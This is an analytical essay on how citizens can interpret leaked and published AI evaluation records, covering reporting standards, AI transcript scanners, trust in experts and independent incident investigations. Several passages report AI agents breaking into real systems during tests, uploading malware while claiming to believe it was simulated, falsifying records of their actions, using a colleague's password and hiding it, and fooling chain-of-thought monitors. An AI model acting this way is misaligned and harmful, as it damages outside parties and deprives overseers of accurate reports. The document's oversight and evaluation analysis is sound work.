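Insiders often go to the press because other routes have failed. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a reporter who covered the leaks by former US intelligence contractor Edward Snowden writes that nearly all the whistleblowers he has worked with first raised their concerns internally. OpenAI's official channel for such concerns ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Transformer argues that whistleblowers may be the public's only way to learn whether companies keep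 their voluntary safety promises.

Publishing documents whole can expose the people who provide them. AIWI describes a report that OpenAI's security team gave a version of ChatGPT access to internal messages and files, then fed it news articles to identify which employees could have seen the leaked information. A complete document would probably make such a search easier than an article would. Editors who print only a paraphrase may therefore be protecting a source, but readers can't tell whether they are doing that or hiding an awkward passage.

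### Fortune and the Anthropic drafts

In March 2026 Anthropic exposed internal material without a whistleblower. The system that stored files for its website made them public by default, and staff had apparently forgotten to restrict some of them. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026, Fortune) reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. The files included drafts about an unreleased AI model and details of a private retreat for chief executives.

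Fortune asked Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, to assess the material. He provided the file count, and other security professionals explained how the exposure had happened. Fortune then told Anthropic, which closed off the files. Fortune published its story the same day. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed it was testing a model it called a "step change" in capability.

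Telling Anthropic before publishing had clear benefits. The title of one image in the files mentioned an employee's parental leave, and the retreat's guests had not chosen to publicise their plans. If Fortune had posted a link to the files first, strangers could have searched them for names. Anthropic's reply also made it very unlikely that the drafts were fake.

The drawback was that once Anthropic had secured the files, most readers could no longer look at the originals and had to trust Fortune's selection from nearly 3,000 of them. Anthropic called the material "early drafts of content considered for publication", and readers could not check how well the files supported that description.

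Pauwels was the right expert to assess the security lapse, but not every claim in the files. The drafts described the new model as the most capable Anthropic had trained. The company was considering making this claim about its own product, and neither a security researcher nor a journalist could check it without test results. The drafts were written as announcements, even though they felt revealing because they were private.

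### The argument for publishing directly

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argues that leaked AI documents should go directly to the public. The contributor says that news outlets tend to write articles that serve their own interests and keep the original documents, and that American journalists may also favour their own government. The contributor wants YouTubers and journalists in many countries to compete with established outlets, so that someone always publishes the documents, and argues that this concrete evidence from inside a company would persuade far more people than speculation about the future.

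The first part of this is plausible. Journalists had the Facebook documents for months before Gizmodo published any large batch, and news organisations like exclusives. But people who publish originals have interests too. The LessWrong contributor hopes that leaks will lead to a worldwide ban on AI research. WikiLeaks once tried to auction material, according to Daily Maverick. Opinio Juris' *The Hypocrisy of Julian Assange* (2010) noted that Assange had promised not to choose material on a whim, and that two days later his lawyers objected when someone leaked documents about him.

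Others on the forum replied that famous whistleblowers had recklessly put lives at risk, and that leakers may misjudge the effect of what they release. The contributor accepts some harm to privacy to prevent a much greater disaster. That position is hard to defend when a redacted version would serve the public nearly as well, as it would have with the cables. AI documents may also contain instructions for an attack or making a weapon, which nobody can withdraw after publication.

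Leaked chat transcripts are also hard to authenticate, because anyone can type a convincing one and readers with only a text file have little to compare it with. According to Slashdot's *The New WikiLeaks*, Distributed Denial of Secrets, a group that publishes leaked archives, first checks whether the material is in the public interest and whether there is a reasonable initial case that it is genuine. Journalists can also ask the company about it, as Reuters and Fortune did. Even a genuine transcript may be false in places, since some of OpenAI's agents altered the records of their own actions.

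Journalists don't always supply the missing context. Readers of The Wall Street Journal learned which girls had answered the survey only after Facebook objected and the slides came out. The climate emails had the opposite problem, because people had the text but not the research behind it. In both cases, readers understood the material best when they had the document, an explanation, and a reply from the people it embarrassed.

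The LessWrong argument therefore supports publishing documents alongside a journalist's story, but gives little reason to leave out the journalist. A newspaper that obtained a leaked AI evaluation could print the score with the test's settings, the number of runs and a few complete transcripts, after removing names and dangerous details. This would give readers more information about that test than most system cards do.

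## Can standard formats or AI tools replace an expert reader?

Readers could also get the context that a document lacks from sources other than journalists. Developers could report every test in a standard format that includes the facts needed to interpret the score. Citizens could also have an AI model read the records for them. Either approach would leave less work for experts, and researchers have published designs and tests of both since 2025.

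### What three formats and one set of guidelines ask for

STREAM is a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under STREAM, a developer explains which threat the test concerns, gives a sample question and answer, and states what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The developer also reports the number of questions, how it marked the answers, which model version it tested, which safeguards were on, and how it tried to get the model's best performance.

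The results should come with the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and, where feasible, human scores for comparison. The developer should also explain how the results led to its conclusion, what would have shown that conclusion to be wrong, whether there was any notable disagreement, and how long staff had to interpret the results before release. This information would fill most of the gaps that earlier reviewers found in company reports.

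If a detail might help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and to print that body's statement in the report. On those points, readers would still depend on experts whose work they can't check. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement and still have run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulated emissions tests as a warning, but a dishonest company could still fill in the form.

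*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for reporting more about the testers. An audit card would state who they were, what they tested and how, what access, time and money they had, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone reviewed their work. Staufer and colleagues based the format on 25 papers and interviews with 10 experts. They also scored 20 reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025, giving each a 0, 1 or 2 for how fully it covered each subject.

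The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for "integrity", which covers how the developer selected and paid the testers. On integrity, 17 of the 20 reports scored zero, including all seven from the outside evaluators METR, Apollo Research and UK AISI. The reports were weakest on the information that takes the least training to use. A citizen who can't follow a hacking test can still see why it matters that a company chose and paid the person who ran it. Some later reports are better. For example, Wijk and colleagues describe their terms, access and payment in their report on the Hugging Face incident.

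*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Readers first see a plain-language summary, and a separate research view presents the same information in technical detail. If a developer has not published its test settings, the research view lists the missing ones by name, while the summary reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The summary also briefly explains what a test measures, its main caveat and its intended use.

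To design the cards, Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 evaluators, AI engineers and policy specialists (10, according to the paper's abstract). They then applied the cards to the published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a test, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on one mathematics test ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and a reader who saw only one of these scores would not know about the others.

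Plain language can leave out important details, however. The summary view reduces the scoring method to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher." That would be true of the invented refund test, but it would omit the fact that the score was the best of five attempts. A reader would have to switch to the research view to find this out, and it would be there only if the developer had disclosed the rule.

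These three teams consulted experts, engineers and policy professionals, but no ordinary members of the public. Reuel and colleagues nevertheless intend the summary view partly for non-technical readers. Their policy interviewees liked the cards, and one called the time saved "huge", but the team has not yet systematically tested how well people can use them. The three studies therefore can't show whether a lay reader would draw better conclusions from these formats than from an ordinary system card.

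Canada's industry ministry, ISED, published the Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance for evaluators, *What information should AI evaluators share?* The guidance recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations, and any conflicts of interest. To explain uncertainty, it gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On other questions of the same kind, the model would probably score between 74% and 89%, so a rival that gets 87 may be no better.

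ISED also advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, methods of bypassing safeguards, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training future models on them. Governments and other trusted bodies could see more than the public, and developers could see their own models' weaknesses in detail. These limits are sensible, but they prevent the public from examining many of the questions behind a score. ISED suggests publishing made-up examples instead, with an account of how the evaluators wrote and checked the real questions. A layperson could learn from an example what kind of test was used, but only an expert with access could judge whether the withheld questions were good.

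### Rewriting "Model scored 62%"

Suppose a system card gives only "Model scored 62%" as the result of a test of solving problems in biology experiments. The table shows a fuller report that includes the main items STREAM requires. Both reports are invented.

| Item | Fuller report (invented) | What a lay reader can now judge | What still needs expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Twelve biologists with PhDs and internet access averaged 48% | The model did better than these experts | Whether they were the right experts and had enough time |
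| Runs | 100 questions, each asked five times; 62% is the average | The score is not the best of five | Whether the questions test skills that a weapon-maker would need |
| Uncertainty | On similar questions, the model would probably score 53% to 71% | The score could easily have been several points higher or lower | Whether the company calculated the range correctly |
| Safeguards | Off; with them on, the model scored 8% because it refused most questions | The model has the knowledge but usually refuses to share it | How easily someone could get round the refusals |
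| Decision | Set before testing: a score of 70% or more would have delayed release | The range includes 70%, so the decision was close | Whether 70% is a sensible limit |

The fuller report shows that a score of 62%, which many people would take for mediocre, beat the experts by 14 points and brought the company fairly close to delaying the model's release. A citizen could reasonably ask why the company did not use more questions when the result was so near its limit. With 400 questions and the same score, the range would narrow to about 57% to 67%, and she could be much more confident that the model was below the limit.

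The format therefore helps her read the result and follow the company's reasoning about risk. It also gives her something specific to disagree with. She may think a company should delay a release when its model outperforms biologists, whatever its score, and she doesn't need a biology degree to hold that view.

But the format does little to help her find out what happened during the test, because she still can't see the transcripts. If half the questions were faulty, as Kirgis and colleagues found with the airline test, every number in the table could be wrong without looking wrong, and an expert would need the logs to tell.

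### How an AI model searches transcripts

When developers do publish transcripts, an AI model can get through them far faster than a person. Researchers call the programs that do this **scanners**. Some look for fixed words or patterns, while others have a language model read the text. A typical search, much like the one that Dubois and colleagues recommend, has six steps:

1. Someone gathers the transcripts and removes incomplete ones.
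2. She turns a broad question, such as "Did the agent misbehave?", into a narrow one, such as "Did the agent pay a refund that the policy forbade?"
3. A quick search picks out the transcripts that seem relevant.
4. A language model reads each of these, or sections of them, according to written instructions. It gives each a label and quotes the lines that support it.
5. A person checks a sample of the labels, including transcripts that the model did not flag.
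6. A person or a model counts the labels and summarises the findings.

Dubois and colleagues had trouble with the third step when they looked for agents that had refused to do the security puzzles. They searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but agents often used different words to refuse. They then had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. In early trials, the model sometimes continued the puzzle instead of classifying the transcript.

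They also warn that language models can report things that are clearly not in the transcript and often handle long texts poorly. Making the model quote its evidence reduces false reports, because a person can look up the quotation.

A scanner that counts error messages by a fixed rule is usually easier to check than one that uses an AI model to judge whether an agent was deceptive. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that keeps the two kinds separate and leaves its built-in model-judged scanners off until the user chooses a model. If published analyses made the same distinction, readers would know which findings depended on an AI model's judgement.

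Errors in selection are harder to notice than errors in summary. A reader can catch a misleading summary by comparing it with the transcript, but if the search missed the transcript, she has nothing to compare and no reason to look. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 transcripts contain a break-in, and a scanner flags 35 of them and nothing else. A citizen could check all 35, find every summary accurate and conclude that there were 35 break-ins. Even if she then read 100 of the other transcripts at random, there would be an 86% chance that she saw none of the 15 the scanner missed.

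### The incident that Anthropic's search missed

Anthropic made an error of this kind in July 2026, when it checked its own hacking tests for break-ins after the Hugging Face attack. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

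Anthropic's search for incidents missed at least one. In September the company explained that it had relied on AI agents because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling records for METR, and found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

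ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* attributed the miss to Anthropic's reliance on AI. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified the three incidents by the next day, so haste may have mattered as much. Nothing in the July report could have alerted a reader, because a figure as exact as 141,006 looks like a complete count. The missing transcripts came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to METR, so the planned investigation was useful before METR read anything.

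The July report also contained an error of interpretation that a careful reader might have spotted. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. Anthropic wrote that the model believed it was in a simulation. But the report also gave the model's reasons, including that the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year. Anthropic added that a human would probably have realized from the effort involved that the upload was real. A layperson who read those passages could have doubted that the model's belief was sincere.

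In September, Anthropic conceded that Claude's statements alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the transcript after adding clues that the environment was real, and the model generally kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. A citizen might have suspected that the first explanation was wrong, but could not have tested it without access to the model.

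Anthropic also widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to review because they showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring, but a method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

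The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* pointed out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them. A company that searches poorly can therefore report an incident to the authorities later without breaking the law.

### How accurate are AI readers?

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) measured how well two AI models could find four kinds of flaw in tests of AI agents by comparing the models' findings with human reviewers' grades for 742 transcripts. The last column of the table gives the share of sound transcripts that at least one of the models wrongly flagged.

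| Flaw in the test | Found by GPT-5.4 | Found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Found by at least one | Sound transcripts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could see the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% | 20% |
| The required form of answer was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% | 13% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% | 17% |
| Tools or software did not work | 74% | 17% | 78% | 17% |

Results varied widely, and they are uncertain because the reviewers confirmed few examples of some flaws. Using both models caught more flaws but raised more false alarms. Judging by the figures, about six in seven of the combined flags for broken tools were wrong. Some false alarms arose because the models lacked context. In the CORE-Bench test, they treated missing software as a fault, although the designers had left it out so that agents would have to install it. A lay reader could easily make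 the same mistake.

The true detection rates may be lower, because a flaw that everyone overlooked would not count against the models. Mohl and colleagues let the human reviewers see the models' findings and acknowledge that the reviewers may have missed flaws too. However, the scanners found problems that people would have struggled to find unaided, including CORE-Bench tasks in which the code contained the answer.

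Finding nothing is weak evidence that a rare danger is absent. Mohl and colleagues calculate that a scanner that catches half of all cases must find nothing in about 120 transcripts before anyone can confidently say that a flaw affects fewer than 5% of them. For a flaw that occurs once in a thousand runs, the same calculation gives about 6,000 transcripts.

The choice of model matters too. Language models of the time had difficulty with *TRAIL*, a 2025 collection of 148 agent transcripts with errors marked in 575 of their 1,987 steps. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes testing three models as judges of whether an AI's reasoning matched its answer. After many revisions to the instructions, only the third, Claude Opus 4.6, gave satisfactory results. A citizen using a cheaper model may not realise that a better one would have given a different answer.

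The labels can also mislead. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents a tool that marks a suspected flaw as "Confirmed" when the AI model puts its own confidence at 80% or more, though most people would assume the label meant someone had checked. According to the paper, these figures are not calibrated, so more or fewer than 80% of the flaws rated at 80% may be real, and an expert still has to decide.

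AI summaries of ordinary documents have similar problems. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists checked about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found that AI summaries of scientific research were far more likely than human-written ones to generalise too broadly. A summary that overgeneralises might turn "the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one scenario" into "the model usually attempts blackmail". Newer models may do better than those tested.

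### Has the citizen removed the intermediary?

An AI tool that selects, explains and judges records for a citizen is acting as an intermediary. It has some advantages over a human expert. The citizen can ask it as many questions as she likes, demand a quotation for every claim, and give the same documents to a competing tool. It is probably most useful for explaining unfamiliar terms, such as the "reducer: max" setting in the refund log. When the records are public, it can also help her establish what happened, for example by finding every post on the German wiki about a particular question.

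An AI tool is less help in judging risk, because it can't read settings or transcripts that the company has withheld. It can set out arguments about what society should do, but a lay reader has no more reason to accept the priorities in those arguments than to accept an engineer's.

The tool may also come from the company under scrutiny. Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's transcripts, and METR's team had to use an OpenAI model to study OpenAI's agents. Dubois and colleagues cite research showing that AI models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. This could bias an analysis even if the company did not intend to influence it.

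An AI reader may also accept an agent's claims too readily, as METR's team found. Anthropic tested whether new AI monitors, which read a model's chain of thought, would have caught its earlier incidents. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated. Anthropic has published the transcript of that attack, so anyone can give it to an AI tool and ask what happened. A tool with the same weakness may repeat the model's claim as fact.

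Using another company's model makes favouritism less likely, but that model may still miss what the first one missed. In Mohl and colleagues' study, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models together caught only slightly more of the cases in which an agent could see the answer than OpenAI's model did alone.

A citizen can test a tool without technical training. She could add an invented break-in to a copy of the transcripts and see whether the tool reports it, much as Mohl and colleagues planted flaws while developing their scanners. If the tool misses the break-in, she should not trust a report that there were none. Even a tool that finds it may miss a subtler one. She can run this test only on records she has, however. The transcripts that Anthropic overlooked in July were not public, so no tool available to her could have found them.

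## When should a citizen rely on an intermediary?

Even with an AI tool, a citizen often has to take someone else's word for what a log means. Socrates raises the same problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks how someone could tell a real doctor from an impostor. Modern philosophers have tried to work out when it is reasonable to trust an expert, and political writers have argued about what citizens who trust experts can still decide for themselves.

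### The argument for intermediaries

The argument has three steps:

1. Judging risk from a log takes knowledge that the log does not contain.
2. Most citizens cannot acquire that knowledge before they need to form a view.
3. They must therefore rely on someone who has it.

Most logs can't show on their own why a model behaved as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro was told to use only one particular tool, and broke the rule when the tool was corrupted. This looked like deliberate deception. But in a second experiment, where the instructions also covered what to do if the tool failed, the behaviour disappeared. Nobody could have learned this from the first log, however carefully they read it.

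However, some of what readers lack is information the developer could publish, not expertise. The reader of the invented refund log, for example, needed four more transcripts and an explanation of one setting. Step 1 is a poor argument for relying on experts when readers lack information because the company didn't publish it.

The classic defence of step 2 is the philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He admits to a "desperate and losing struggle with freshman calculus" and doubts that he could ever understand the evidence for relativity. Even people with more talent have limited time. Hardwig accepts that he could stop depending on some experts, but argues that if he tried to do so on every subject, he would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A retired accountant with a free winter might learn to check one company's system cards, but she couldn't also check the safety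 of her medicines and the local bridges.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors. Preparing the equipment for the experiment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about another 50. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in their own paper had been worked out.

Hardwig's view becomes controversial at step 3. He argues that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without any evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. It can then be irrational for her to think for herself. She may raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether they matter.

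Relying on an intermediary works only if somebody has the relevant knowledge. Hardwig defines an expert as someone who has studied a question at length, and he thinks this makes her more reliable when study is an effective way to answer that question. An engineer who explains what an agent's command did to a server easily meets this standard. Cotra says there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an expert's forecast on that question deserves more weight than a citizen's hunch but much less than the engineer's explanation.

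The word "must" in step 3 is also too strong, because a citizen can often suspend judgement. Hardwig recommends this when the best experts disagree. A voter may have to take a side before an election, but someone who has just read an alarming headline usually doesn't.

Finally, Hardwig points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Most people who know about the Hugging Face attack relied on a journalist, who relied on METR's team, which relied partly on an AI model's reading of the transcripts. That model's readings tended to reflect the agents' point of view. A citizen who trusted the journalist and METR for good reasons was also trusting the model, which she probably knew nothing about.

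### One approved interpreter?

These three steps don't imply that the public needs a single approved interpreter, or that the developer should withhold the original records from everyone else. Hardwig's own reasoning counts against both conclusions.

He allows a layperson to refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such faults matter less among experts, he says, because biased colleagues "will be found out" when others test their arguments. But if only one body has the original records, no other expert can test its arguments properly. Laypeople's trust therefore depends on giving those records to more than one group of experts.

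Protecting a victim's privacy or keeping instructions for an attack secret may be a good reason to withhold a transcript, but neither depends on whether citizens would understand it. A better argument for withholding is that original documents can mislead people, as the "hide the decline" email did, but that email's readers needed more context published alongside it.

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a flood of information can leave people more confused about whom to trust. People need information they can assess, which is a useful test of what to publish. They should be able to follow a claim, check some of it and question the person who made it. O'Neill wanted people to trust the trustworthy and distrust the rest, not simply to trust more.

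Several gigabytes of logs fail this test, and so does a verdict without reasons. METR's check for missing transcripts does much better, because a layperson can follow the method and see why the result matters.

In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that demands for public justification can damage expert work, because experts often act on reasons that outsiders can't grasp. Experts who have to justify themselves publicly may make up simpler reasons, which is dishonest, or do only what they can easily justify, which makes their work worse.

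A tester who has read hundreds of transcripts may sense that a model is behaving oddly before she can say why. If she expects to have to justify every hour of her work to a newspaper, she may drop the suspicion and run another multiple-choice test, because a percentage is easy to defend.

Nguyen accepts transparency as a way to catch bias and corruption, but argues that it also does harm. Experts can reduce that harm by justifying their subtler judgements to other experts, who need the records to assess them. His argument does not justify companies leaving out the number of runs or the threshold for concern, since stating these would not distort anyone's work.

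### Lippmann and Dewey

In *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925), the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that modern life was too complicated for anyone to have an informed opinion on every public question. He thought people instead acted on simplified pictures of the world, which others could manipulate. He wanted independent experts to gather facts, mainly for the officials who made decisions.

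Lippmann left the public the small but important job of supporting or opposing the people in charge during a crisis. Citizens could decide which to do by looking for rough signs of who was behaving reasonably, such as whether they were following a settled rule or doing as they pleased. He thought open debate might not solve a problem but would tend to expose the partisans. The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI was close to what he had in mind, because it was about whether the company had followed its own published framework.

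The philosopher John Dewey replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). He accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis and agreed that experts should carry out the investigations. But he thought experts cut off from the public would become a class with its own interests and would not know what people needed. He wrote that the person wearing a shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He thought citizens needed "the ability to judge of the bearing of the knowledge supplied by others" on their common concerns, rather than the skill to investigate.

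For AI records, Lippmann and Dewey disagree mainly about what should happen after experts read the logs. Lippmann's experts could report to a government office, much as companies do under California's law. Dewey's would also have to report to the public, in terms that let people debate what to do.

### Capture and gatekeeping

Dewey's worry about a class of experts is partly about what economists call **capture**, in which a watchdog comes to serve the industry it watches. Capture doesn't require bribery. For example, before two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing's employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft best.

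AI evaluators are at risk of capture by the companies they test even if they take no fees. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With this money, METR doesn't have to please paying clients, but it still depends on companies for access to transcripts, which they can refuse. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, and that the team had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

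An honest intermediary can still be a gatekeeper, because it has to decide which questions to ask and whose objections count. Specialists in catastrophic risk might study an AI agent's hacking for weeks and never ask whether the agent gives bad advice to people facing eviction. If only those specialists have access, nobody else can investigate that question.

One argument for involving the public in evaluation is that people can contribute without programming, because what counts as a harmful answer depends partly on experience. A tenant who has been through an eviction may notice bad advice that an engineer would miss. Some evaluations have already involved the public. In 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a large computer security conference, tried to make leading companies' chatbots misbehave. At a February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, participants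 did similar testing and also tried out AI in areas of Black life.

Public testing is a good way to decide what evaluators should look for and what should count as failure. It is much less useful for interpreting agents' records, because an agent's transcript may run to millions of tokens, while a chatbot's answer is short and usually makes sense by itself. A company can also treat participants as unpaid testers and ignore their priorities. Dewey's argument requires that participants have some influence over what happens next.

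### When does disclosure change behaviour?

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared 18 disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007), including nutrition labels and car safety ratings. They found that for disclosure to work, people have to notice the information, understand it and change what they do. The organisation that disclosed it then has to notice their response and improve. If any step fails, the information may be public for years without effect.

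From 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County had to display a hygiene grade where customers could see it before going in. Early research found that fewer people went to hospital with food poisoning afterwards, but in a 2019 reanalysis, Daniel Ho and colleagues attributed the apparent effect largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak. The grades are still a good model of how to reach people when they are making a choice, though the evidence that they prevented illness is now weak.

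Most disclosures about AI don't reach people when they are making a decision the information would help with. Someone choosing an assistant for email has little reason to care how it scored on a biological weapons test, because her own choice is unlikely to harm her. Legislators, insurers and large customers have more reason to care and more power to make a company respond.

Fung, Graham and Weil point out that intermediaries can help people benefit from disclosures they never read. Small investors rarely study company accounts, but they benefit because analysts do. For AI, an intermediary could tell a hospital's purchasing manager which agents have ignored instructions during tests, and under what conditions. But developers may then work on improving their ratings and neglect whatever the ratings leave out.

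### Choosing between two analysts

The argument so far has assumed that a citizen can recognise a good intermediary. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence she might use to do this when two experts disagree. An invented case shows how they apply to AI.

A developer runs a test 100 times. It tells an office agent to collect sales figures using one approved search tool, then makes the tool fail. In 30 runs, the agent gets the figures with a colleague's password and doesn't mention this in its report. Two analysts publish readings of the result:

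- **Hill** says the agent knew the rule and hid the fact that it had broken it, so the company should delay the release.
- **Novak** says the instructions did not cover a broken tool, so the agent was confused and clearer instructions would solve the problem.

Goldman begins with *the analysts' arguments*. A citizen can check some claims directly. If the company publishes the reports, for example, she can see whether they mention the password. She can't easily check whether the agent's chain of thought is a reliable guide to why it acted, but she can watch the debate. If Novak answers each of Hill's points and Hill never answers Novak's, Goldman thinks this is some evidence that Novak knows more, though he warns that a polished debater can give the same impression.

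Another reason for caution in AI is that an expert may be unable to answer a rival because she lacks access to the model rather than expertise. Suppose Novak reports that with clearer instructions, the agent took the password in only one run out of 100. Hill may have no answer because the company let only Novak run the model again.

The citizen could also look at *how many other experts agree*. If nine researchers support Hill, their agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, because they may all have read the same summary. Goldman uses probability to show why a shared source matters. Let H be the claim that the agent was hiding its actions, X be Hill, and Y be a second researcher. P(a | b) means the probability of a if b is true.

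```
new odds of H = old odds
    × P(X says H | H is true) / P(X says H | H is false)
    × P(Y says H | X says H, H is true) / P(Y says H | X says H, H is false)
```

Suppose Hill would make this claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. A citizen who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%. If the second researcher is just as reliable and examined the transcripts independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if she would repeat Hill's claim whether it was true or false, the last fraction is 1 and the citizen should stay at 80%, even if eight more people like her repeat it.

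Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not generally true and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's opinion could carry weight in at least one way. If a respected statistician has studied Hill's earlier work and decided to trust her, the endorsement is evidence of Hill's reliability even if the statistician never opened the transcripts, though it is weaker evidence than an independent reading.

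*Credentials and other experts' appraisals* are Goldman's third kind of evidence. Hill may have a doctorate in statistics and Novak ten years' experience in computer security, but neither qualification shows that they can interpret an agent's behaviour. The field is too new to have an established licence, and people may read too much into past work. METR had to tell people not to regard it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. California's planned register of auditors may eventually help.

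The fourth kind, *interests and biases*, is often easier for a layperson to find. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies funded by nonprofit organisations and 5% of those funded by drug companies. If Novak consults for the developer, the citizen has a reason to trust him less.

But Hill may work for a campaign group that raises more money when people are afraid of AI, in which case both have an interest. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to detect. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funds may exaggerate how strong their evidence is, especially to outsiders. AI safety researchers could exaggerate the evidence of danger, and company researchers could exaggerate the evidence that their safeguards are good. Even clear evidence of bias does not show that a claim is false.

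Goldman thinks past track records may be the best evidence. A layperson can't calculate when the next eclipse will happen, but she can see whether it arrives on the day an astronomer predicted. If Hill has repeatedly and correctly predicted which models would misbehave after release, the citizen can recognise her skill without sharing it.

Track records are much less useful when disasters are rare. Suppose Hill thinks a disaster has a 5% chance each year and Novak thinks 1%. Ten years without one would have a 60% chance if Hill were right and a 90% chance if Novak were right, so that record would favour Novak by only 1.5 to 1. If the company fixed the agent because of Hill's warning, the absence of a disaster would not count against her at all.

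Analysts could build better track records by making smaller predictions. Before the second experiment, Hill and Novak could each publish how often they expected the agent to take the password under clearer instructions. If Hill predicted 25 runs in 100, Novak predicted 2, and the agent took it in 1, any reader could see that Novak was closer.

That result would support Novak's explanation, but it would not show that the agent was safe. Real instructions are often incomplete, and a business may not want an agent that takes a colleague's password whenever its instructions leave something out. The citizen could therefore agree with Novak about the cause and with Hill about delaying the release. She needs an expert to tell her how often the agent breaks the rule and under what conditions, but she can decide for herself how much rule-breaking to accept.

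### Four ways to organise the work

Hill and Novak's dispute would be easier to settle if both could see the same records and rerun the model. Several designs would give outsiders this sort of access, though they differ in who controls it.

| Design | Access | Control of publication | Funding | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal | Transcripts, models, staff and training data, if the company agrees | Negotiated with the company | Mostly donors, in METR's case | The report and whatever evidence the company clears |
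| Investigator modelled on the NTSB | Whatever the law lets it demand | The investigator, within legal limits | Taxpayers | The report and a public file of evidence |
| Structured access | Set levels of access to models and information | A separate agreement | Whoever hires the evaluators | Depends on that agreement |
| Competing analysts | The same records for every team | Ideally each team | A shared fund, donors or government | Where the teams disagree, and the data if released |

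METR published its proposal on 28 July 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's May report had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers lead the investigation of the worst ones or review it in depth. The researchers would read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data for similar incidents. They might also train a model without part of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a narrower investigation to establish basic facts first, and a full one to take weeks or months.

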